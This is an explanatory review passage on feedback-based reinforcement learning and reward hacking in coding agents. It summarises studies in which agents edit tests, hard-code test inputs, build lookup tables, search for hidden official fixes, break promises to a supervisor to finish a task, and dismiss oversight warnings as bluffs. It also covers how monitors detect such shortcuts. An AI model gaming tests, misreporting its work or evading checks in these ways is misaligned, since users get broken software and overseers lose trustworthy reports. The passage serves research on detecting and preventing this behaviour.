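In *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model first attempts a problem several times without help. If every attempt fails, a person, another model or the model itself reads the attempts and describes what went wrong and how to fix it. The model then tries again with the comment inserted into a fixed place in its reasoning. This continues until an attempt succeeds or the allowed number of rounds runs out. If the rounds run out without a success, the problem has no effect on the weights.

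A separate checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and in the required format, and 0 otherwise. The comment doesn't affect this reward. When some of the new attempts succeed and others fail, GRPO trains the model to make the successful ones more likely and the failed ones less likely. Training therefore encourages the model to use the comment, but not to please its author. If the comment contained the answer, though, the model could earn the reward by copying it.

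Sometimes a comment works so well that all the new attempts succeed, and GRPO again has no difference to learn from. *MulFeRL* then compares each success, $y^+$, with one of the failures from the previous round, $y^-$. Leaving out an optional margin, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\tau\,[\,s_\theta(y^+; c_{\text{new}}) - s_\theta(y^-; c_{\text{old}})\,]\big).$$

Here $c_{\text{new}}$ and $c_{\text{old}}$ are the model's inputs in the two rounds, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences count. The score $s_\theta$ measures how much more likely an answer is under the model being trained than under a fixed reference model, averaged over the answer's length. The loss falls as the successful answer's score rises relative to the failed one's.

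Li, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 mathematics problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and three on science and general reasoning. These are the percentages of correct answers for some of the methods they compared:

| Training method | How it uses comments | Average of eight benchmarks | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Not at all | 30.16 | 13.33 |
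| GRPO | Not at all | 39.58 | 16.00 |
| SDPO | Imitates a copy of the model that has read the feedback | 38.83 | 14.67 |
| Critique-GRPO | Revises answers in light of critiques | 42.83 | 20.67 |
| MulFeRL | Tries again when every attempt has failed | 46.26 | 24.00 |

MulFeRL beat GRPO by 6.68 points on average. The benchmarks score single answers, so the model gets no comments on failed attempts. At least some of what it learned with comments therefore carried over to problems without them. Part of the gain could also come from the extra attempts that MulFeRL makes on hard problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 competition problems, so the 8-point gain there is between two and three more correct answers.

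### Learning to do without the comment

Another approach trains a model to work without comments. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, use one network as both teacher and student. The teacher's input includes a comment on the student's attempt. This comment may come from a critic model or from a program such as a compiler. The student is given only the problem.

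The method alternates between training the teacher and training the student. In the teacher's turn, it learns from the student's successes and failures to use the comments to tell good attempts from bad ones. In the student's turn, the student writes an answer $y$ to problem $x$, and training reduces the difference between its next-token probabilities and those of the teacher, $q$, which has read the comment $C$:

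$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x, C, y_{<t})\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are the same. The sum includes a term for every token, so the student gets guidance throughout its answer. With a pass-or-fail reward, a long solution with one small arithmetic slip gets a score of zero, the same as nonsense.

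Earlier versions of this approach, including SDPO, didn't train the teacher to use comments. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues argue that such a teacher soon has little left to teach an improving student, and that its guidance can do harm if the comments are unreliable or it misinterprets them. A bad comment can therefore affect the student's weights even though the student never sees it and isn't rewarded for agreeing with it.

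Their method did better than both ordinary reinforcement learning and earlier teacher-student methods on scientific reasoning and programming. On difficult mathematics, and when training started from a base model, ordinary reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards eventually did best. Training with teacher-student methods typically collapses in these settings, and their method delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. In the *MulFeRL* comparison, which also used a base model and mostly mathematics, SDPO likewise scored slightly below GRPO. MulFeRL beat both by using comments only to find correct answers and taking the reward from the checker.

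## Coding agents that read test results

MulFeRL used comments to help a model and a separate checker to set its reward. For a coding agent, the same test run often provides both the feedback and the reward.

### Editing, running and stopping

Suppose an agent has to write a function that counts how many multiples of $k$ between two limits have as many even digits as odd ones. It reads the description, writes a draft and runs the tests. One test sets the limits to 10 and 20 and $k$ to 3. The expected answer is 2, but the draft returns 3. The multiples of 3 in that range are 12, 15 and 18, and 15 shouldn't count because both its digits are odd, so the agent works out that it forgot the rule about digits. It adds the rule, runs the tests again and stops when they all pass.

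The agent learned from the failed test that the function shouldn't count 15, which is information about the task. It also learned that the draft would fail if the grader used the same test, which is information about its reward. A line such as "11 of 12 tests passed" would have provided information mainly about the reward, because it doesn't show what to fix. The expected answer can help with either the task or the reward. The agent can make the test pass by working out why the answer is 2 and fixing the function, or by adding a line that returns 2 whenever the inputs are 10, 20 and 3.

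Passing the visible tests is a good reason to stop only if those tests determine the grade or cover the task well. If hidden tests determine the grade, the agent has reason to keep checking cases that the visible tests leave out. When the visible tests keep failing, the agent must either report that it is stuck or find another way to make them pass.

A model can learn a lot about a programming task from its tests. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, gave five models 148 hard programming tasks. With only a short description, the models solved between 15.5% and 24.4% of them at the first attempt. When the prompt also included the text of the tests, they solved between 37.2% and 54.7%, a range that includes runs in which the prompt told them not to use the tests.

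The models therefore used the tests, even when told not to. But the same tests graded their answers, so the success rates don't show how much of the gain came from understanding the task better and how much from fitting the code to the tests. A model that has read an expected answer also probably can't write code as if it didn't know what the function should return.

### When matching the visible tests pays

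Suppose that honest work passes every test, visible and hidden, 40% of the time. The agent could instead write code only to match the visible tests. Such code always passes those tests and always fails the hidden ones. The designers grade a share $s$ of episodes on the visible tests alone and use the hidden tests in the rest, and the agent earns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Matching then earns $s$ on average, while honest work earns 0.4. If the agent matches with probability $p$, the gradient for matching is

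$$p(1-p)(s-0.4).$$

Matching increases expected reward once $s$, the share of episodes graded on visible tests alone, exceeds 0.4. Training therefore strengthens the habit when $s$ is 50% and weakens it when $s$ is 30%.

The threshold is the success rate of honest work. On a task where honest work succeeds 5% of the time, matching earns more reward on average than honest work once $s$ exceeds 0.05. If honest work succeeds 90% of the time, $s$ has to exceed 0.9. An agent that can tell hard tasks from easy ones could therefore learn to match on the hard ones and work honestly on the easy ones under the same grading policy.

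Reading the test results makes a third strategy possible. The agent works honestly first, and matches the tests only if they still fail. Suppose that incorrect honest work always fails at least one visible test. The strategy then earns

$$0.4 + 0.6s.$$

The combined strategy earns more than honest work for any $s$ above zero, and more than constant matching for any $s$ below one. With 10% of episodes graded on visible tests alone, constant matching earns 0.1, honest work 0.4 and the combined strategy 0.46. There is no longer a threshold because an agent whose honest work has failed gives up no reward by switching to matching. It needs the test results to determine when to switch.

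Designers can restore a threshold by penalising code that matches the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. If the penalty is $c$, switching pays only when $s > c(1-s)$, or

$$s > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

A penalty of 0.5 puts the threshold at one third. To apply the penalty, the designers need a way to distinguish matched code from honest code that is wrong.

Researchers sometimes set $s$ to 1 on purpose. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes training four models on programming-contest problems with rewards from an evaluator that the models could exploit, plus a reward for using the required format. A stricter evaluator also checked the programs, but only for auditing. Comparing the two pass rates shows how much of the apparent success is genuine. In this design, the strict evaluator can't discourage cheating because it doesn't affect the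 agent's reward.

### Tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating

In ordinary tasks, code that solves the problem usually also passes the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests so that they contradict the task description. In the counting task above, for example, it changes the expected answer from 2 to 3 and leaves the description alone. A correct function now fails, so any agent that passes must have violated the description. The pass rate therefore measures how often the agent cheats.

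The researchers altered 103 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and 349 from SWE-bench, where agents repair real software projects. Each task had a "one-off" version, in which one expected value was wrong, and a "conflicting" version, in which two tests required different results for the same input. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit several times, with feedback on what had failed. The main instructions forbade editing the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description.

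GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the researchers also gave agents a phrase they could submit to end the run and ask for human help.

| Model | Cheating rate with the main instructions | Cheating rate with the way out added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | Much less of a reduction |

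GPT-4.1 rarely cheated. The large drops for GPT-5 and o3 suggest that much of their cheating happened because they had no acceptable way to stop. An agent determined to pass by any means would have kept cheating instead of using the phrase.

Looser prompts also raised the rates. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate rose from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate rose from 1% with the strictest prompt to 92% with a loose one. The loosest prompt asked the agent both to follow the description and to pass all the tests. An agent that passes the tests when the two conflict is still obeying one of its instructions, so the 92% is weaker evidence of pursuit than the 54%.

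Some agents cheated by editing the tests, and others by writing code that recognised a test's inputs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter so that a function would return a different answer the second time a test called it. When a test required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote a class whose values counted as equal to any string. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

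All of this behavior fits the earlier definition of pursuing a signal, but it doesn't show whether the agents valued passing for its own sake. An agent might also have concluded that the tests were right and the description was out of date, as sometimes happens in real projects. In one run, Opus 4.1 justified following a wrong test by citing backward compatibility, and the researchers could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. A sincere belief that the tests were right is a less plausible explanation when an agent writes a class that equals every string.

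Letting agents submit more than once raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. Both changes are in the direction expected under the combined strategy. The comparison may understate how much test results matter, because the agents had tools for running code, and even those with a single submission could run the tests before submitting.

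### Removing access to the tests

Zhong and colleagues then compared three levels of access on the SWE-bench tasks.

| Access | Cheating on the impossible tasks | Performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | Frequent | High |
| Read only | No longer possible by editing tests; other methods still worked | About as high as with full access |
| Hidden | Near zero | Lower |

Hiding the tests hurt honest performance because the agents lost information that helped them do the task. Read-only access avoided this problem. It reduced cheating especially well in Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing the tests, but it couldn't stop an agent from writing code that recognised a test's inputs. Agents could see the same information with read-only access as with full access, so the difference in cheating between those two conditions came from the ability to edit the tests.

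Hiding the tests removed the means of cheating, so the near-zero rate doesn't show that agents stop wanting to satisfy tests they can't see. In the altered counting task, an agent that couldn't read the tests had no way of knowing that the expected answer was now 3. It would have returned 2 and failed whether it was determined to pass or cared only about the description. Most of the few agents that passed had written code general enough to handle unexpected tests.

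The experiment also used only finished models, whose weights didn't change. It measured how they behaved when they could read tests, so it can't show whether reading tests during training had taught them to cheat. To find out, researchers would need to run the comparison proposed earlier for game agents, replacing the score with visible tests and using the impossible tasks as the final evaluation.

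### Agents that search for hidden answers

Results for hidden tests look different when an experiment counts attempts as well as successes. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran nine models three times each on 20 tasks from three large software projects, including the Linux kernel. The agents could read the code but not edit it, and had to write a plan for the fix. The tests were hidden, the network was blocked, and Gui had removed later versions of the code from the project's stored history, so the agents could not read test results or look up the answer.

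Nearly every model looked for one anyway. The agents typically began with an honest attempt and started searching when they got stuck. They looked through the project's history for a later commit (a saved change) containing the official fix, then through the raw storage where deleted commits can survive. Some went on to search the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and speculated that "maybe the target commit exists in origin objects!" When its searches failed, it went back to planning the fix itself.

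So agents could have made many attempts despite the near-zero success rate in *ImpossibleBench*. Gui's study doesn't show whether hiding the tests made such attempts rarer, because it had no condition in which the agents could see the tests.

Copying the official fix also differs from matching visible tests because it gives the user working software, even though the designers intended the agent to work out the answer itself. An agent that recognises a test's inputs leaves the user with broken software. Searching for the fix is therefore poor evidence that an agent prefers passing tests to solving the problem, although searching for the tests themselves is stronger evidence.

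Gui defines cheating broadly. The definition counts listing the computer's installed libraries as the most serious kind, because newer source code might be among them. Yet an engineer might list them to find out what a program can use, and Gui accepts this point for one task, which involved a faulty build system. That task accounts for the only behaviour flagged in Claude Opus 4.8 across all 20 tasks. By contrast, Opus 4.1 had a 50% cheating rate in *ImpossibleBench*, but the two experiments are too different to measure a trend.

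Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. The timing of the searches fits this explanation, since an agent trained in such environments would have earned reward by looking for the fix after failing to solve the problem itself. However, Gui didn't train any models or study the developers' environments. A model could also have learned the shortcut from programming text, where looking up an existing fix is ordinary practice.

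More models tended to search on tasks that models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Zhong and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their agents cheated more on impossible versions of tasks that were originally easy. At least part of this difference comes from what each study measured. Zhong and colleagues counted only successful cheating, and an agent may need to understand a complicated project before it can fool the tests. Gui counted attempts, which don't require that understanding, on tasks that agents might still solve honestly.

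### Failing hidden tests without cheating

Researchers often measure reward hacking by comparing agents' results on visible and hidden tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from reading a common data format to building an operating-system kernel. Each visible test covered a single feature. The hidden tests combined features in ways that the task description also required, so a complete program would pass both sets. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely.

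The most extreme case involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" then looked up each test program and returned the saved output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A search program that managed the run kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it selected the one that used the table.

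These figures can replace the invented ones in the earlier example. If the reward is the visible pass rate in a share $s$ of episodes and the hidden pass rate in the others, the table earns $0.97s$, while the genuine compiler earns

$$0.53s + 0.43(1-s) = 0.43 + 0.10s.$$

The table earns more once $s$ exceeds about 0.49. The search program behaved as if $s$ were 1.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. In a database task, the agents often wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts didn't work together. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this gap as reward hacking, even though they say it wasn't deliberate. The agent may simply have built the program badly and had no failing test to alert it.

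*Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a stricter standard, because passing visible tests and failing hidden ones doesn't by itself prove reward hacking. Its monitor checks for values copied from the visible tests, or for fixed answers that could only work on them. By that standard, the lookup table is reward hacking and the database program probably isn't. The gap between visible and hidden results is a good measure of how far visible tests overstate quality, but it doesn't reliably show whether an agent was pursuing those tests.

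Adding more informative visible tests sometimes helped, as would be expected if agents fail the hidden tests because they lack information. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. The researchers suggest that extra tests help an agent that could already do the work, but make little difference or do harm when the work is too hard for it.

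More capable models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench* but generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*. An agent can pass every test in *SpecBench* by doing the task well, which more capable models do more often. In *ImpossibleBench*, an agent that does the task well fails, so greater skill can raise a model's score only by making it better at cheating.

### Visible tests during reinforcement learning

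In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team used an automated review to check attempts by the coding model Qwen-Turbo during training for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. The most common was visible-test overfitting, meaning code specialised to the tests that the agent could read, which appeared in 30% of the attempts. The agent altered the program that runs the tests, or its settings, in 8.3% of attempts, and changed the tests or their expected outputs in 3.7%.

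In one example, the agent was repairing Carbon, a library for working with dates. It found that the tests set the default conversion factors between units of time and expected calendar arithmetic, then made the code check for those defaults. The Qwen Team is right to say only that this "may overfit" to the tests, because a date library could have good reasons to treat custom factors differently.

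Attempts with visible-test overfitting passed the grader's tests 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. The other attempts must therefore have passed about 63.6% of the time:

$$\frac{0.600 - 0.30 \times 0.516}{0.70} \approx 0.636.$$

Methods such as GRPO compare attempts at the same problem, so an average over different problems doesn't show whether training discouraged overfitting or strengthened it. Agents may overfit mostly on hard tasks, after honest work has failed. If honest attempts at those tasks pass only 40% of the time, a 51.6% pass rate is an improvement.

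The Qwen Team also ran reinforcement learning with and without a monitor that reviewed what the agent did and penalised suspicious shortcuts. These are the averages on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

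A developer who looked only at the total would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. In that run, test results could stay good even as the share of passes without a flagged shortcut fell sharply late in training.

Changing the reward was therefore enough to change what the agent learned. But the monitor mainly targeted searches for the official fix, so the table doesn't show that visible-test overfitting also declined. The same monitor supplied the penalty and classified the results. The Qwen Team updated its list of shortcuts during training, but a shortcut missing from the list would still count as a clean pass.

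### Training with a verifier's error messages

Sometimes an agent reads output from the same program that sets its reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny. A Dafny program comes with a formal specification, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it for every possible input. This is a much stronger check than running a few tests, but it is only as good as the specification.

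In Tan's first experiment, the model made one attempt per problem and never saw the verifier's output. The average reward on problems held out from training rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. When Tan inspected some of the answers, he found that the model was exploiting weak specifications. One problem, about packing cowbells, formally required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned zero. In another, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

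The prompt included each specification, so the model could read the grading rule but not the verdict. It learned to exploit the rule without feedback during the episode. After Tan removed problems with weak or revealing specifications, the held-out reward in a new run peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097.

Tan then let a model try each of the filtered problems up to four times. After a failed attempt, the next prompt contained the failed program and the verifier's error messages. A success on attempt $t$ earned

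$$0.75^{\,t-1},$$

so the first attempt was worth 1 and the fourth about 0.42. A program that changed the specification or bypassed the verifier received a penalty of 0.5. During training, the share of held-out problems that the model solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%.

Tan compares this with the 9.7% at the end of the earlier run, but he warns that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The new model had 30 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, was trained differently, and had four attempts instead of one. A cleaner test would give the same model four attempts in both conditions and withhold the error messages in one.

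The logs suggest that the messages themselves were not much help. Tan recorded these outcomes:

| Outcome | Attempts at training problems | Attempts at held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 800 | 320 |
| Solved on the first attempt | 242 | 87 |
| Solved after a failure | 14 | 3 |

The model became better at writing first drafts, which it wrote before seeing any error messages, but it seldom repaired a program that had failed. In over half the training cases where the first attempt failed, it later submitted an empty or nearly empty answer. Tan describes one successful repair, in which the model reformulated a condition that the verifier needed for its proof.

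The slow start described earlier may explain this. The model almost never repaired a program successfully, so training had few successful repairs to reinforce. The discount also made each successful repair worth less than a success on the first attempt.

### Test output compared with a game score

Test results and game scores both let an agent see how well it is doing, but they differ in ways that affect what it might learn.

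| Question | Game score | Test output |
|---|---|---|
| How close is it to the reward? | Usually very close if training rewards points | Identical if the same tests decide the grade; otherwise an estimate |
| How useful is it for the task? | Often only slightly, since the rest of the screen shows what to do next | Often very useful, since a failure can show what to fix |
| Does the agent choose to look? | No, the score is in every frame | Usually yes, by running the tests |
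| Can the agent alter it? | By playing, or by exploiting a bug | Often, by editing the tests or writing code that recognises them |

Test output is so useful that training strongly encourages a coding agent to read it, whatever the agent is aiming for. Frequent test runs are weak evidence that an agent is pursuing the signal, since a careful programmer also runs tests often. The agent's next edit is stronger evidence. An agent that adds the missing rule about digits is using the signal to do the task, while one that adds a line just for the inputs 10, 20 and 3 is pursuing the signal. Running tests also leaves a record, so researchers can see when an agent looked at the results, whereas in Amidar they had to alter the display to find out whether the agent was using the score at all.

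Test output also gives an agent more opportunities to learn pursuit, because a coding agent can often make a test pass without doing the task. Each time the grader accepts such a pass, training strengthens the behaviour that produced it. A game agent has fewer of these opportunities because it can usually raise the displayed score only by earning points, much as the robot with the locked bin could raise its total only by picking up rubbish.

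Designers of coding environments can show the agent some tests and grade it on others. The agent keeps the information it needs for honest work, but the earlier calculation suggests that nearly every episode has to be graded this way. If even a few episodes are graded on visible tests alone, an agent whose honest work has failed can gain by matching those tests, unless the designers also penalise matching or reward the agent for reporting that it is stuck.

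## Agents that respond to graders they were never shown

A coding agent that can't see the tests may still have a fair idea of what they check. It has read many test suites in training, and it may have completed thousands of tasks graded by similar tests. If it writes its code to suit the tests it expects, it is reward-seeking, even though its input contains no score, test result or grader comment.

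### How beliefs can stand in for a display

Language models start reinforcement learning with some knowledge of graders, because their pretraining text describes unit tests, reward models and safety evaluations. Volunteers in psychology experiments can similarly guess what an experiment is about and behave accordingly. Knowing about graders can affect which strategies a model tries, although it doesn't give the model a reason to please them. Suppose that catering to the expected grader earns 8 points more than ignoring it, as following the display did in the earlier example. Training would take about 137 steps to raise the habit from 1% to 50%, but only about 18 if pretraining had already raised it to 10%.

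During reinforcement learning, an agent can also learn regularities in how its work is graded. Suppose a company grades all its mathematics tasks on the final answer alone, and all its essays with a reward model that favours confident claims. The agent never sees a grade, but training strengthens bare answers in mathematics and confident claims in essays. The agent can tell from a task's wording which kind it is, so it can respond to the grader as if it had been shown it. This works only for features of the grader that stay the same, which the rewarded letter in the four-shortcut example does not.

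An agent trained in this way might have learned to sound confident in essays, as the Llama model learned to write "Tuesday", without having any beliefs about graders. To distinguish such a habit from reward-seeking, researchers can change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses questions of coding style that have no right answer. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a one-line expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. The researchers finetuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and meeting transcripts. In one set, an OpenAI code grader favoured comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership favoured loops. The other set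 reversed these preferences.

Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half about each party. The documents described the parties' preferences but not how AI models responded, because a model might imitate such a description. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each wrote comprehensions. In the simplest tasks, the prompt asked for a short Python function and didn't mention a grader.

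Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. The researchers gave the grader and another party conflicting preferences because of a problem in their early trials, where the documents covered only one party's preference. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from its documents that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that wants to help users might copy the grader's style because it assumes users share it.

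Let $f$ be a style and $\neg f$ its opposite, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party. If $R$ is the share of answers written in style $f$, the gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means the grader's preference influenced the model more than the other party's did. If the documents had merely made comprehensions more familiar, both copies would have used them more often and the gap would have stayed near zero.

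A rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the first and second rates in the formula above, this is

$$\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

The researchers used three pairs of coding styles: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. The parties were the grader, OpenAI's leadership, language model users, and a fictional EU law, which the researchers expected to matter least.

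### Testing the measure on models with known habits

Before relying on the gap, the researchers tested whether it would identify what a model had learned to please. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the right party in all three. In the version trained to please the grader, for example, the gap between grader and users was 81 percentage points for comprehensions. The version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and to a lean towards the grader in the original model.

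They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to get their code accepted by editing the unit-test files. These are the average gaps in favour of the grader on short Python tasks, again for comprehensions:

| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
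| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning only to edit tests would not explain a change in a model's coding style. The larger gaps suggest that training to hack tests also made the models more responsive to graders in general. Redwood's impression was that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly than Kimi K2.5, which fits the difference in their results.

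These models could edit the tests during training, so the rise from 33 to 86 points doesn't show what reinforcement learning does to an agent that can't see or reach its grader.

### The trend in o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. The checkpoints came from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three pairs of styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. They averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks.

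The gap between the grader and each of the three other parties grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The researchers put the probability of an increase at essentially 100% for each pair. Gaps among the other three parties changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on short Python tasks, but on a set of tasks that combined coding with ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

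A late checkpoint might have responded more strongly only because it recalled the documents more often. On ten of the task sets, among the answers with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned the preferences in the documents rose from about 1% to 11%. When the researchers counted only answers in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still very probably grew, but that restriction left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten sets.

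When the models mentioned a preference, it was nearly always the grader's. In one published example, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks, didn't mention that the leadership liked double ones, and used single ones. Such a model may be following the only preference it recalled, without having chosen the grader over its developer. Graders and code are closely related subjects, so a coding task could make the model more likely to recall the grader. Højmark and colleagues propose testing this by setting the grader's preference against the official Python style guide, but they haven't run the test.

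### Breaking a promise when the grader rewards success

The honesty tests are harder to explain this way, because in at least some cases the model recalled both sides of the conflict. New documents described a grader that rewards finishing a task by any means and leaders who demand honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model needed a file-editing tool to finish its work, but a supervisor would grant the necessary rights only if the model promised never to use that tool. The table shows the share of runs in which the model made the promise and then broke it to finish the task.

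| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and that these would fail if the model kept a promise not to use the tool. It made the promise and used the tool anyway. A second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. The late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, while the early checkpoint's behaviour depended on this only slightly.

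The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewards finishing as it had before the finetuning. Only the opposite belief changed its behaviour much. The checkpoint may already have assumed that graders reward finished work, a reasonable guess after long training on coding tasks. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after finetuning in both conditions. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because all the documents discussed honesty.

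### What the gap cannot distinguish

A model might show a gap in the grader's favour because it values the grader's approval for its own sake, or because it wants approval only to avoid modification and so protect a different goal. In either case, its behaviour would change when its beliefs about the grader changed. The measure therefore can't settle Turner's question of whether models come to value reward itself.

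The gap also shows only which of two named parties has more influence. Something the researchers didn't include, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might have more influence than either. A small gap could mean either that the grader has little influence on the model or that finetuning didn't instill the intended beliefs. Finetuning could also change a model in ways unrelated to those beliefs, although the researchers point out that their documents never showed a model acting on a preference.

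The evidence of a trend comes from one training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, mentions related evidence from another company, Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled. However, a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it.

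### A stray field that contradicts the user

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a simpler test of models from the same kind of training. The user asks for one kind of number, but a stray field in the prompt contains a hint that an odd number will earn reward. The researchers count following the hint as gaming.

The model followed the hint when the field was called "reward", but not when it was called "cost", "loss" or "evaluation". With "score" and "grade", it became more likely to follow the hint as training went on. A model that obeyed any conspicuous hint would have followed it under every name. The label "Cost" had a similarly weak effect in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*.

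The late checkpoint consistently gamed more than the early one when the researchers reworded the instructions. It even followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being very hard to reason about, after decoding the hint step by step in its reasoning. In some runs, it still followed the hint when the researchers told it in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it to.

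Warning the model that it might be caught didn't eliminate gaming either. One prompt stated what percentage of responses would be checked, and the late checkpoint sometimes gamed even when a check was almost certain. Another warned that a human would read the reasoning behind any response that broke the user's instructions. In some runs, the model decided that this was a bluff because the dataset was too large for anyone to review.

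The released version of o3 gamed less than the late checkpoint. Participants in the discussion attributed this to o3's safety training but disagreed about what that training had changed. One thought it had mostly removed the behaviour for good reasons. A researcher involved in the work thought o3 was partly just better at recognising alignment tests, but had not yet checked this for the stray field.

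They also disagreed about the model's motives. One commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term plan would be foolish to expose itself over a toy problem, so the gaming suggested that the model only wanted reward in the current episode. The researcher replied that a model could game and still have such a plan, because it might correctly expect that nobody would retrain it over something so minor. The model's reasoning was too long and convoluted to show whether it had a hidden plan.

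It is not public whether fields like these appeared in o3's training. If they appeared and predicted the reward, the checkpoints could have learned to read them like any other visible signal. If they didn't appear, the model must have connected the word "reward" with its own grading in some other way, perhaps from pretraining.

Other tests that state the grader's preference in the prompt gave less consistent results. Højmark and colleagues ran five, including a version of the number task. The early checkpoint followed the grader's preference more often in two, the late checkpoint did in two others, and they tied in the fifth. When the researchers put their coding-style conflict in the prompt, both checkpoints favoured the grader's preference, the early one often more strongly.

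Højmark and colleagues attribute this mainly to the late checkpoint's habit of reasoning about what a test is for, which makes its final choice hard to interpret. That checkpoint also followed instructions less reliably in general. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers discount the prompt results partly because they had expected reward-seeking to grow. The disagreement between methods makes the trend less certain, but it doesn't weaken the main finding that both checkpoints responded to beliefs about a grader.

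### Learning to predict an evaluator before exploiting it

OpenAI hasn't published everything that o3 could see during training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied models whose input is known. They trained several open models on programming-contest problems. Their main results come from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which saw only the problem statement, without tests, test results or a description of the evaluator.

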